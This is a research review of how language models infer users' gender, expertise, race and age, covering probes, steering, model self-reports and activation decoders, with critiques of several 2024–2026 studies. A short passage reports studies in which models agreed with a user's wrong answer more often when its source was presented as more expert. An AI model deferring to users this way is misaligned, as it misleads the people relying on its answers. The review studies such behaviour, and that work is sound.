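Testing the probes for the three larger models could also help identify the cause of the male default. If the training conversations cause it, all four gender probes should lean male on neutral messages, provided they were trained on the same conversations. If it arose by chance when the probe was fitted, the size of the lean should vary, and some probes might lean female. A male lean in all four would not prove that the training conversations are the cause, because the models themselves could all represent users as male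 by default.

Measuring how wrong the default is requires messages from real people, whatever causes it. One commenter asked whether the author had a set of messages from users of known gender. Chen and colleagues had one, made up of Reddit comments, but many of those comments may contain strong cues. Comparing the errors for men and women on short comments without obvious cues would be more informative. A probe that starts at 94% male should label nearly all of those writers "male", including the women.

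## Inferred user expertise

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a score that should track how capable a model infers a user to be at a particular job. TalkTuner's education probes, by contrast, sorted users by schooling. The competence score has no fixed scale, whereas a gender probe returns a probability, so a reading of 94% can be compared with the real share of men among users.

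### The expertise direction

Fuentes and Mueller wrote two sets of sentences that mention no profession. Expert sentences included "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and novice sentences included "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." They averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence and took the difference-in-means direction, e, from the novice set to the expert set.

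The expertise score of a new prompt is the projection of its last token's activation, h, onto that direction:

E = h·e / ‖e‖

Here ‖e‖ is the length of e. The method needs no labelled users and has no intercept. Fuentes and Mueller applied it at one middle layer in each of three small chat models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

For the main test, GPT-5 wrote 100 work questions for each of 20 common US occupations. A quarter of the questions suited someone with no experience, and the rest suited people with 2, 10 or 20 years. The questions for developers range from the difference between frontend and backend development to how to retire internal tools with little disruption.

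Fuentes and Mueller expected a model to write more complex answers for users it represents as experts. They measured complexity by averaging two standard formulas:

Flesch–Kincaid = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Dale–Chall = 0.1579 × (% of unfamiliar words) + 0.0496 × (words per sentence)

On documents rewritten for three levels of English learner, the average rose from 8.8 for elementary texts to 10.0 for intermediate and 10.7 for advanced.

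Steering along e changed the reading level in the expected direction. When a developer asked what to include in a first pull request (a proposed code change), Llama-3-8B normally recommended a small, well-documented contribution. When steered towards "novice", it began by explaining what a pull request is.

These were large interventions. The average expert sentence scores ‖e‖ higher than the average novice sentence, so when Fuentes and Mueller added 5e, they raised the score by five times that gap. They also report no comparison with random directions. Their steering shows that e can change how a model writes, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the much smaller differences that ordinary prompts produce.

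Another test kept the question fixed and changed only the user's stated job. Each prompt ended with a sentence such as "For reference, I am a developer", naming either the relevant profession or one from an unrelated field. Prompts naming the relevant profession scored higher in nearly every case. The higher scores could reflect the model's estimate of the user's expertise, or only the match between words such as "developer" and "pull request". Prompts that end with "my neighbour is a developer" would help to distinguish the two.

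### Demographic statements

Fuentes and Mueller then replaced the profession with a demographic statement, such as "For reference, I'm a woman." All three models gave adults higher scores than children. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, but not Gemma-2-2B, also gave college graduates higher scores than people who had never attended college.

Scores also varied with attributes that shouldn't matter, such as race and income, and the differences don't follow a single stereotype. Gemma-2-2B scored White and Black users above Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

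The paper contradicts itself about race and gender. Its main text presents the racial differences as evidence of bias, but the caption of the chart showing them reports no significant differences by race or gender. The appendix mostly supports the main text, describing substantial differences between groups defined by both race and gender, especially when the prompt gives no profession. In Gemma-2-9B, Black women and Hispanic women scored highest and White men scored considerably lower. Gender differences also varied by profession and model, so they could cancel out in an average over 20 professions.

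The caption fits the reading levels in the same chart, which barely changed with race or gender, but it is too sweeping for the scores. However, the appendix gives no significance test for the combined groups. Fuentes and Mueller generated 10,000 answers per group, but the score depends only on the prompt, so the sample for each group is 2,000 prompts, all built from the same template.

Adding the user's profession, as in "I'm a woman, and I'm a developer", reduced most of the irrelevant differences. This again partly conflicts with the caption, according to which a profession often increased the variation in Gemma-2-9B. Where the differences shrank, the models may have given more weight to relevant evidence, but word order could also explain the reduction. Fuentes and Mueller read the score at the full stop, which comes straight after the demographic term in the shorter prompts and after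 the profession in the longer ones. Putting the profession first would show how much of the reduction comes from word order.

The answers changed less than the scores. Income was the main exception, as high-income users got more complex answers in most professions. In Gemma-2-9B, low-income users scored high on expertise, so we would expect the opposite from the scores. Something other than the expertise direction must therefore have influenced the reading level, at least in that model.

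Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases inside a model. That may be true, but reading level is a narrow test of behaviour, because an answer could leave out useful advice without becoming easier to read. Each answer also stopped at 100 tokens, so the readability formulas covered only its opening. Small differences in the score might have no effect on answers, whatever their length.

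### Hiring decisions

The second experiment adapted a task from a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks. Fuentes and Mueller gave each model 111 résumés for an IT job, changed the names to suggest a candidate's race and gender, and asked for a yes or no. They steered the models with e and with a second direction, e_H, derived from résumés that did or did not fit a job:

| Model and direction | Hired, steered towards expertise | Hired, no steering | Hired, steered away |
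|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, e | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, e | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, e | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, e_H | 50.7% | 48.9% | 39.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, e_H | 81.1% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, e_H | 100.0% | 95.3% | 2.7% |

The clearest result for e is in Gemma-2-2B, whose hiring rate moved by about 25 points in each direction. This result is also good evidence that a direction derived from sentences about studying a topic affects the model's behavior in a very different task. The results for e_H are less independent, because Fuentes and Mueller chose the layer and token for e_H by how strongly it pushed the models towards "yes" on 20 of the IT résumés.

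Without steering, the scores explain much less. Candidates whom Gemma-2-2B accepted had an average score of 35.07, compared with 34.84 for those it rejected. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates scored slightly higher, at 0.17 against 0.16, even though steering against e cut that model's hiring rate by more than half. A direction can therefore have a strong effect when researchers push on it and still not explain the model's ordinary decisions. (The Llama comparison is weak, as the model rejected only 21 of the 444 versions of the résumés.)

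The direction e may also capture more than expertise. Fuentes and Mueller built similar directions for other qualities, including leadership, creativity and collaboration, and most of them pointed much the same way as e. The direction for experience did not, which is odd because e is based on sentences about years of study. Steering towards e may partly make a candidate seem impressive in general.

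Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender in any model. The main text claims that the internal scores did differ, but the appendix reports no significant differences in those scores either. In Gemma-2-9B, the four groups' average scores on e ranged only from 67.01 to 67.28. The case for a hidden demographic bias therefore depends on the professional questions.

### A score without a zero point

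The same résumés scored about 35 in Gemma-2-2B, 67 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.16 in Llama-3-8B. This doesn't mean that Gemma-2-9B considered the candidates twice as competent as Gemma-2-2B did. Each model's activations have their own scale, and a large part of them is common to all texts. If m is the average activation and d is what distinguishes one prompt from the average, the score is:

E = m·e / ‖e‖ + d·e / ‖e‖

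The first term is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular user. Subtracting the activations for novice sentences from those for expert sentences removes what they share from e, but a new prompt's activation still contains m. The sign of a score is also uninformative. In Gemma-2-2B, the résumés scored about 42 for leadership and −15 for reliability, but this doesn't mean that the model represented the candidates as high in leadership and low in reliability.

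The score can therefore show that one prompt lies further towards "expert" than another, but not that a default user counts as an expert. It also can't show collapse onto one group, because it doesn't assign probabilities to groups.

Reporting the scores on a common scale would help:

E′ = (E − average novice score) / (average expert score − average novice score)

A typical novice sentence would then score 0 and a typical expert sentence would score 1. Readers could see whether the 0.23 gap between accepted and rejected candidates is large or negligible, which they can't tell from the published figures. The reference sentences would have to end the same way as the prompts, and researchers would have to read both at the last token.

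A score of 0.5 on this scale still wouldn't mean a 50% chance that the person is an expert. To convert scores into probabilities, researchers would need data from people whose expertise is known, and the result would depend on the share of experts among them. Chess ratings provide such labels for Karvonen's players, but for carpenters and developers, researchers would first have to decide who counts as an expert.

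### The score of a bare question

Fuentes and Mueller don't report a score for a question with no statement about the user, which would be the closest thing to a default. That score would be hard to compare with their others, though, because a bare question ends in a question mark and their prompts end in a full stop. A neutral ending such as "For reference, I'm a person" would make the comparison fairer.

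Changing the profession named in the prompt changed the score of the same question, so difficulty alone can't determine the score when a profession is named. With bare questions, only the question text varies, so any difference in score between two of them must come from their difficulty, subject or wording.

Part of that difference could reflect a sound inference about the user, since people with 20 years of experience ask different questions from apprentices. But a model may also represent difficulty as a property of the question, whoever asks it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that linear probes could predict human-based difficulty ratings from activations before the model began to answer. An expertise score could therefore also reflect the difficulty of the question.

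Researchers could average the bare-question scores at each of the four experience levels in the GPT-5 questions, then repeat the test with the user saying that the question came from someone else's exam. If the hard questions still scored as high, the score would measure question difficulty more than the user's expertise.

*ExPerT* (2026) separates a user's usual expertise from the expertise suggested by the current question. It prompts GPT-4.1 to estimate a baseline from the user's other messages and to let the current question shift that baseline only by a limited amount. A probe could do something similar by averaging over many questions from one person, but not for a default reading, where the user has no earlier messages.

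Another way to get a zero point is to measure what a model's answers imply about the user when the prompt doesn't describe them. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for dozens of attributes while building a training set. GPT-4.1-mini judged which value of an attribute each answer implied, with "none of the above" as an option, and they averaged its probabilities. To get a baseline, they repeated this for each question without any description of the user. They kept an example only if the description raised the probability of the correct value by more than one percentage point. This guarded against defaults such as answering as if the user were American.

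For expertise, the same baseline would give the probability that the answer to a bare question is written for a novice. That probability would still describe the answer more than the model's estimate of the user, since a model may explain its terms to everyone because that is safer when it doesn't know who is asking.

*Who's Asking?* (2025) compared models' answers to medical questions from patients, caregivers, practitioners and users with no stated role. Answers to practitioners contained about as much knowledge as answers to users with no stated role, while answers to patients contained 15% less on average. By that measure, the default user, whose role is unstated, resembles a practitioner. But the models refused 8% of questions with no stated role, which is closer to the 9% for caregivers than to the 5% for practitioners. The default user therefore doesn't seem to have the same level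 of expertise on both measures.

### Do models represent stated expertise?

The earlier study *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) concluded that models ignore what users say about their expertise. It tested seven models on multiple-choice questions accompanied by a user's incorrect opinion. On average, the models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time. Describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced practitioner changed the rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model.

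In Llama-3.1-8B, the average activations for the three expertise levels were also very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.997 between intermediate and advanced users. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model doesn't encode expertise. But a cosine of 0.997 is an angle of about 4 degrees, and a linear probe can separate two groups that far apart if the activations within each group vary little along the direction between the two averages. Wang and colleagues compared the averages and plotted the main directions of variation, but didn't train a probe. They also used the final layer, while Fuentes and Mueller used middle layers.

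The behavioural result also has a counterexample in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which used medical exam questions that three models had answered correctly. The same wrong hint misled the models more as its supposed source became more expert, from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. Using only questions the models could answer may have made the effect easier to see. Stated expertise therefore affects agreement in at least some settings, and the overlap that Wang and colleagues found can't rule out that models represent it.

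### Expertise that nobody states

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) studied expertise that a model has to infer from conversation. Llama-3.3-70B played both sides of 28 research-planning chats between high-school students, junior researchers, researchers and professors, under instructions not to mention credentials. Linear probes then predicted the partner's level of expertise from the activations just before each reply.

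Probe accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 of 80 and fell to near chance by layer 40. A classifier given five features of the wording, such as hedging and sentence length, reached 32%. This baseline is much weaker than Garg's counts of words and letters, so it can't show how much the wording alone reveals.

Each model also had access to its own role, which gave some information about its partner's level. Two of the seven pairings matched equals (researcher with researcher and professor with professor). Guessing the partner's most likely level from the speaker's own would be right 43% of the time. The probe was much more accurate, but it was trained on only 56 examples.

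To test whether the model used the information about expertise, Okamoto and Sarti took two chats that differed only in one speaker's expertise and added the difference in activations to one of them. They measured how far this moved the output of a probe at the last layer, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the full difference between the chats. The effect was 0.01 when they added the difference at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. They conclude that the model represents expertise in early layers but uses it only in later ones.

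The late effect is less surprising given that few layers remain to undo a change made near the end. Another possible explanation for the early result is that the edit reached only the last token, so later layers could still draw on the rest of the original conversation through attention. The experiment still shows that the layer where a probe is most accurate can be a poor place to intervene, as with TalkTuner's reading and control probes.

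The speaker who goes first in these chats has no evidence about its partner, because it has only its own instructions and a neutral prompt to begin. The correct probe reading at that point depends on how the speakers were paired. If the speaker is a professor, the partner has a 50% chance of being a professor, a 25% chance of being a high-school student and a 25% chance of being a junior researcher. If the speaker is a high-school student, the other three levels are equally likely. Okamoto and Sarti report the probes' accuracy by turn but not their probabilities, so whether the probes start from these values is unknown.

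Holmov and colleagues come closer to measuring a model's default assumption about user expertise as a probability. One of their 13 attributes is the complexity of the user's reasoning, which can be simple, moderate or sophisticated, and they train their probes to predict the probabilities the model itself assigns to these options. They describe the average user their models represent by gender, continent and income, among other attributes, but don't report how sophisticated that user's reasoning is.

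## Conversations with real users

TalkTuner's reading probes were 94% to 98% accurate on users invented by language models. Probes did far worse in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, where Neplenbroek and colleagues trained them on conversations by people who had reported their own age, gender, education and other attributes.

The conversations came from two public datasets. PRISM has 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models. Participants could talk about anything in 3,113 of them and were told to discuss their values or something controversial in the rest. The Community Alignment Dataset supplied 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States. About three quarters of these began with one of 560 prewritten prompts, such as a request for popular cafes in Pondicherry.

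The participants in both datasets came from data-labelling platforms, so neither dataset is a random sample of chatbot users. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that its sample skews young, white and educated.

### Probe scores

Neplenbroek and colleagues fitted linear probes on the last token's activations at every layer of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each attribute, they trained one probe on all the groups in the data and another on only two groups of equal size, such as PRISM participants aged 18–24 and those aged 55 or over.

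The best macro-F1 was about 40 out of 100 with all the groups and about 70 with only two. In some of the later layers, the probes beat both random guessing and a constant answer for every attribute except education in PRISM. English proficiency was the easiest to predict.

The score of 40 is better than it looks, because macro-F1 weights rare and common groups equally, and few participants were non-binary, Muslim or widowed. In a sample that is half male and has a small non-binary group, a probe that always predicted "male" would score only about 22.

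The score of 70 is easier to interpret because it corresponds to roughly 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. If such a probe is calibrated, its average probability for the group it predicts is also about 70%. A gender probe that was 94% confident about most of these conversations would therefore be badly overconfident. Neplenbroek and colleagues report F1 scores but no measure of calibration.

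Even these modest scores could be too high if one person's conversations ended up in both the training and test sets. PRISM participants contributed about five conversations each, and Community Alignment participants about 22.

### Why role-played users are easier to classify

Much of the gap probably comes from how little real users reveal, since they mostly just ask for what they need. Chen and colleagues' invented users had an identity to act out, and Garg found that their wording alone was nearly enough to identify it.

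In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used a language model to classify 1.24 million messages from people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. The model labeled only about one message in a thousand as disclosing gender. Each message could have only one label, so a mention of a husband might have been labeled as family life instead, but plain statements of gender were rare.

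The opening prompts in the Community Alignment Dataset are prewritten, which removes more evidence about the participants. A question about cafes in Pondicherry reveals little about a participant who didn't choose to ask it, so a probe has to rely on the later turns.

Real people's writing can still reveal a lot about them, as the TalkTuner follow-up found with Reddit comments. How much it reveals depends on how much evidence the text contains.

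Low probe scores don't show that a model missed something, because the conversations may contain little evidence about the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that models struggle to infer demographics from a single conversation, but they compared the probes only with random and constant answers, not with human readers, who might do no better.

### Kimi's guesses

Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, to infer seven attributes from each PRISM conversation. Kimi had to choose one option per attribute and could not answer "unknown". It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused the others, which were generally about controversial topics.

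| Attribute | Kimi's accuracy | Accuracy of always naming the most common group | Group that Kimi overpredicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5% | 52.8% | 18–34 |
| Gender | 58.6% | 49.8% | Male |
| English proficiency | 70.4% | 58.9% | Native speaker |
| Education | 33.0% | 59.7% | Middle |
| Marital status | 58.3% | 59.3% | Never married |
| Ethnicity | 68.4% | 73.2% | White |
| Religion | 58.8% | 59.9% | No affiliation |

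(The study reports micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when every conversation gets exactly one label.)

Kimi did better than the constant answer only for gender and English proficiency. The last column comes from the study's confusion matrices, which show how often users in each group received each label. Kimi never labelled anyone as 55 or over.

As with neutral messages, predicting the most common group more often than it occurs can be a reasonable response to weak evidence. An ideal guesser would choose another group only when the evidence was strong enough, so on average it would do at least as well as always predicting the most common group.

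By that standard, Kimi's guesses about education and ethnicity were poor. Its accuracy for education was no better than random. Kimi overpredicted "middle", which is almost certainly not the most common group. The most common group made up 60% of users, so a model that often guessed it should have scored well above 33%. Since the sample skews educated, that group must be "high", so Kimi's default doesn't match the base rate in this sample.

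For ethnicity, Kimi labelled too many users "White" overall, but it also gave other labels to many users who were White. It scored 4.8 points lower than always answering "White" would have. In every 100 conversations, it therefore mislabelled about 5 more White users than it correctly labelled users of other ethnicities.

About half the users in the sample were men, so the sample doesn't justify guessing "male" more often than "female". Kimi's 58.6% accuracy on gender could mean that it was right about 59% of the men and 59% of the women. It could also mean that it was right about 79% of the men and 38% of the women, and labelled about 70% of all users "male". Kimi overpredicted "male", which suggests the second pattern. But the prompt didn't tell Kimi that the sample was balanced, and guessing "male" more often would have matched ChatGPT's first users, who were mostly men.

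Kimi did better on gender than the constant answer, so it can't have always given the same label. Labels alone don't show how strongly it defaults to one option, but its weights are public, so researchers could record the probability it gives each option and compare these probabilities with the actual shares.

The order of the options may have contributed too. Five of the seven overpredicted groups, all except "White" and "middle", came first in their lists in the prompt. Shuffling the lists would measure this effect. Telling Kimi the sample's base rates would show how many of its errors come from assuming the wrong population, and how many from misreading the conversations.

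### Whole ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Garimella gave Llama 3.3 70B much more text per person, using the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their demographics, then asked the model to infer each user's gender, age group and country. It identified the gender of about 76% of users, while always answering "male" would have been correct for 66%.

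Llama identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. Its labels were about equally reliable, with 79% of "male" labels and 76% of "female" labels correct. The gap in identification rates is not clear evidence of a strong male default, because two-thirds of the sample were men, and a fair guesser with imperfect evidence would also misclassify a larger share of the women.

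The same behaviour would be unfair in a sample with equal numbers of men and women. Llama's "male" labels would be right only 66% of the time and its "female" labels 86%, so it would be labelling too many people "male".

Zaman and Garimella also measured how much of a history the model needed before its answer became and stayed correct. For gender, it needed an average of 21% of the history for men and 37% for women. They describe this as men's gender being revealed faster, but a model that guesses male by default would produce the same gap, because it would be right about men from the start.

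The model had other defaults. It didn't identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over, who were 6% of the sample. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom 113 times out of 124. None of these users lived in either country, though those may be sensible guesses for English-speaking chatbot users in general.

### "White" unless the user's race is stated

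Tonneau and colleagues, in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested more directly what race models assume by default, by including prompts with no added cue to race. They showed three models requests for health, salary and legal advice, and asked whether the user was Black, White or "unknown". Without an added cue, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B answered "White" for nearly every prompt, while GPT-5.2 defaulted to "unknown".

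The instructions encouraged guessing. They stated that most of the texts contained demographic cues, and they told the models to answer "unknown" only if a text had no meaningful signal. Llama and OLMo hardly used "unknown", even though it was allowed for texts without cues.

The researchers then added cues that the user was Black. These were the shares of prompts for which the models answered "Black":

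| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| African American dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists) | 5–11% | 0% | 9–36% |
| Earlier conversation by a Black user | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Llama defaulted to "White" even when there was good evidence against it. The researchers chose the names most strongly associated with each group, and the list for Black Americans included Tyquan and Lashunda. Llama answered "Black" for only 11% of the prompts with names from that list. White Americans outnumber Black Americans several times over, so "White" is the most accurate single answer when a text gives no evidence, but names like these should easily outweigh that base rate.

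The earlier conversations are a weaker test because they may have contained little evidence of race. They came from PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset, which Neplenbroek and colleagues also used. The probes in that study predicted ethnicity from Llama 3.1 8B's activations better than giving the same answer every time would, so the model's activations probably held some information about race that its answers didn't reflect.

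### Group differences in advice

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested whether a user's conversation changes the advice that follows. They added questions about salaries, government benefits, medical care, law and politics (50 per subject) to the end of the conversations and collected answers from Gemma, Llama and Qwen3.6 27B.

The models often treated demographic groups differently, but only slightly. Where recommended salaries differed by a statistically significant amount, the gap between the two most distinct groups was $342 on average and $883 at most. On the other subjects, the two most distinct groups got different answers to at most about two questions out of 50. Individual conversations varied much more, by up to $20,000 in salary and half of the yes-or-no answers.

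To explain this variation, the researchers fitted regressions that predicted the advice from the user's demographics and features of the conversation, such as its topic, emotions and readability. Topic was generally the strongest predictor. The regression for Llama's salary advice after Community Alignment conversations explained 78% of the variation. Conversations about luxury travel were associated with higher recommended salaries, while those about budgets and job searches were associated with lower ones.

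According to the paper, participants received the prewritten opening prompts at random. If so, the study provides good evidence that the topic itself changes the advice, since the people who discussed luxury travel did not differ systematically from the other participants.

PRISM's topics are much broader, with only 22 categories, and they explain less. The researchers compared pairs of PRISM users and averaged the gap between the salaries that Gemma recommended to them:

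| | Same demographic group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

The gap was nearly $200 larger when the topics differed, but at most $25 larger when the groups differed. Most of the gap remained when both topic and group matched, so other features of the conversation mattered more than either.

### Topic as a proxy

A model can respond differently to different groups because they discuss different topics, even if it infers nothing about its users. In PRISM, younger people and non-white people discussed job searches more often, and conversations about job searches led to lower recommended salaries. Younger users could therefore get lower salary recommendations without the model estimating their age.

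Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this idea by adding topic to regressions that already included demographics. The weights on the demographic features fell by 15% on average, which they take as confirmation that topic acts partly as a proxy. The separate results for each dataset, an average fall of 21% for Community Alignment and 9% for PRISM, make this less convincing.

If topic were a proxy for age or race, the pattern should be the opposite, because PRISM users chose their topics while most Community Alignment users didn't. A randomly assigned topic can't indicate a person's age or race. PRISM's broad categories may have hidden part of the effect, and Indian and American participants may have received different opening prompts. The regression method could also explain the pattern, since it penalises large weights and can shrink weak predictors when stronger ones are available. The link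 between age and job searches is better evidence that topic acts as a proxy.

Topic can also mislead researchers who use probes. A probe might associate job searches with young users, and younger age readings would then correlate with lower recommended salaries. That correlation could look like age discrimination by the model even if the model responded only to the topic.

### Different cues, different conclusions

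Tonneau and colleagues compared how much each cue changed a model's advice relative to its answer without a cue. Two lists of names for the same racial group produced almost identical changes, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and stated race, 0.7 between conversation histories and other cues, and 0.49 between dialect and other cues.

The type of cue mattered more than the group. Changes for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the cue type was the same, but changes for the same group correlated at only 0.66 across different cue types. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race got the more favourable outcome.

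Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found much higher correlations, from 0.91 to 0.96, between six cues in seven models. The two results are compatible because Weeber and colleagues correlated the raw answers, which depend heavily on the question regardless of the cue, while Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted the answer given without a cue.

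Weeber and colleagues also found that differences in how models treat groups depend on which cue reveals the user's group. When users stated their age, gender or race, the models treated groups significantly differently in 20 of 24 tests. With real people's conversation histories, they did so in nine, and in seven of those nine, no other cue produced the same differences. Experiments in which users state their race or gender are therefore a poor guide to how a model treats people who never mention it.

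A cue can change advice without any sign that the model has inferred the user's group. Tonneau and colleagues found that OLMo never answered "Black" on the basis of dialect, yet dialect affected its advice more than it affected the other two models' advice, lowering the salaries OLMo recommended by 8%. If OLMo was responding to the dialect itself, correcting its estimate of the user's race would not remove the difference.

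## Asking in words instead of probing

Researchers can also learn what a model assumes about its user by asking it. They can take its answer, read the probability it gives each possible answer, or train a second model to describe its activations in words. These methods don't depend on a probe's intercept, but each has its own defaults, which can change with the wording of the question.

### Guesses about dating profiles

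In 2024, researchers gave GPT-3.5 essays from 2012 OkCupid dating profiles, averaging 300 words each. They left out profiles containing words that gave away the author's gender. After each essay, they asked a question, such as whether the author was male or female, and recorded the probability of each answer.

They scored these probabilities with a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for all possible answers. The score runs from 0 to 2, and with two groups it is twice the score in the earlier examples. For every author, the baseline uses each group's share of the population as its probability.

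| Attribute | Accuracy: baseline | Accuracy: GPT-3.5 | Brier: baseline | Brier: GPT-3.5 | Brier: GPT-3.5 recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Education | 56% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 53% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

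A model that was right about gender 86% of the time and always 100% certain would have a Brier score of 0.28. GPT-3.5 scored 0.27, so its probabilities were hardly more useful than bare labels. Recalibrating them lowered the score to 0.17 while accuracy stayed about the same, so GPT-3.5 had ranked the essays well but was far too confident. For age, it was more accurate than the baseline but had a worse Brier score. Reading a model's own probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee better calibration than fitting a probe.

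When guessing sexual orientation, GPT-3.5 often gave straight authors another label instead of defaulting to the largest group. Of the authors, 93% were straight, but only 67% of the guesses were correct, so at least 26% of all authors must have been straight and mislabeled. With weak evidence, the model's estimate should have stayed close to the base rate.

Essays in which people describe themselves to potential partners contain plenty of cues, so these results can't show what a model guesses by default. Accuracy in guessing gender fell by about 10 points on students' essays about set topics. GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model at the time, was not clearly more accurate than GPT-3.5.

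Much newer models also make confident mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six frontier models on texts that were more or less formal than the author's age would suggest. The models misjudged ages with poorly calibrated confidence, and explaining their answers did not lead them to correct the mistakes. These texts were chosen to be misleading, so the error rate on ordinary writing is probably lower. But Neplenbroek and colleagues found that on ordinary chats, Kimi K2.6 did better than always giving the same answer for only two of seven attributes.

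### Reporting an age estimate

A model's estimate of its user can change during a conversation. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* trained age probes for Llama-3.2-3B on 600 of the TalkTuner conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote chats in which someone from a different age group takes over after two messages, such as a mother who takes over after her child goes to bed. In 48 of the chats the new user announces the change, and in another 48 only the topic and style shift.

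When the new user announced the change, the probe's reading moved to the correct group almost at once. Without an announcement, the shift took between zero and two turns on average. The probe identified adolescents fastest, with no delay in either version.

That speed may be misleading. In one example, an adult took over from a child without saying so, and the probe classified the user as "adolescent" for several messages. If the probe classifies a mixture of childish and adult messages as adolescent, it will appear to detect a new adolescent immediately, whatever that person writes.

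The model was much worse at stating the age group than the probes were at predicting it. When asked to choose between child, adolescent, adult and older adult, it answered "child" for most conversations in every group. The test favoured that answer because "child" came first in the question and, when a reply mentioned several groups, only the first one counted.

In a second version, the model had to reply with a random six-character code assigned to the user's age group. Accuracy was again low, and highest for children. Neplenbroek and colleagues' age probes had also drifted towards "child", but in this case the probes were accurate and only the model's answers defaulted to "child".

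Steering the activations towards the correct age group improved both kinds of answer, and steering away from it made the codes less accurate. The model's answers can therefore reflect a steered estimate at least some of the time. The plain answers could improve without any estimate of the user, because the steering directions also favour age-related words and may make "child" or "adult" more likely to appear. The codes are a stricter test because they are random strings with no connection to age. A comparison with random steering directions would make the result more convincing.

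### Training a decoder

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, trained a language model to answer questions about a second model's activations. They wanted it to report revealed beliefs, their term for what the second model's replies imply about the user. If someone asks what to wear to a wedding and the second model suggests a dress, the reply implies that the user is a woman.

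They began with 80 attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. For each value, they generated system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation) describing such a user, along with questions whose answers should depend on the attribute. In one example, the system prompt describes a user who exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. They trained only on examples where the reply reflected the description. For Llama-3.1-8B, this left 78,964 of 399,232 examples.

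The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its input is a row of question marks followed by a question in English, such as what the model thinks the user's nationality is. Choi and colleagues replace the activations at the question marks with ones from the original model, and train the decoder to give the answer that matches the revealed belief. They take activations only from the user's message, so the decoder can't read the description directly from the system prompt.

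A decoder answers questions asked in words, which makes it more flexible than a probe. Choi and colleagues held back six attributes, including gender and age group, and a decoder trained on the other 74 could still answer questions about them. On texts in an unfamiliar format, their decoders trained on all 80 attributes also did better than linear probes trained on the same examples.

On real conversations from PRISM, the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B matched users' stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on PRISM users' actual gender did. But the probe was trained for a different target, so this doesn't show that a decoder works better than a probe.

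The 73% is also hard to judge without knowing what share of the revealed beliefs were "male". If 73% were, a decoder that always answered "male" would score the same.

For Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder matched users' gender 47% of the time. Asking the model an open question scored 26%, and a multiple-choice question scored 6%. The decoder did better than asking, but always answering "male" would have done at least as well, since about half of PRISM's participants are men. Guessing between male and female would have scored far higher than 6%, so the model must nearly always have chosen the remaining option, "non-binary". It may have used that label to mean "unknown", which the question didn't offer.

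### Does the decoder invent a user?

A decoder that writes sentences could in principle answer that the model has inferred nothing about the user. Its training did little to encourage that answer, because every example came from a conversation where the model's reply implied a definite attribute, and the answers named that attribute. In the tests, the decoder also chose from a list of groups with no "unknown" option.

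The decoder's uncertainty can still show in how it divides probability between the groups. Choi and colleagues read these probabilities and average them over different orders of the options, which removes one source of false defaults. But they report only how often the top answer was correct, so it is unclear whether the decoder splits its probability evenly on a neutral message or gives one group 94%.

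One way to find out is to run the decoder on the baseline questions, which had no user descriptions, and compare its probabilities with what the model's replies implied. If the decoder confidently answered "monthly" when the replies about calories implied nothing about the user's exercise habits, it would be making up that answer.

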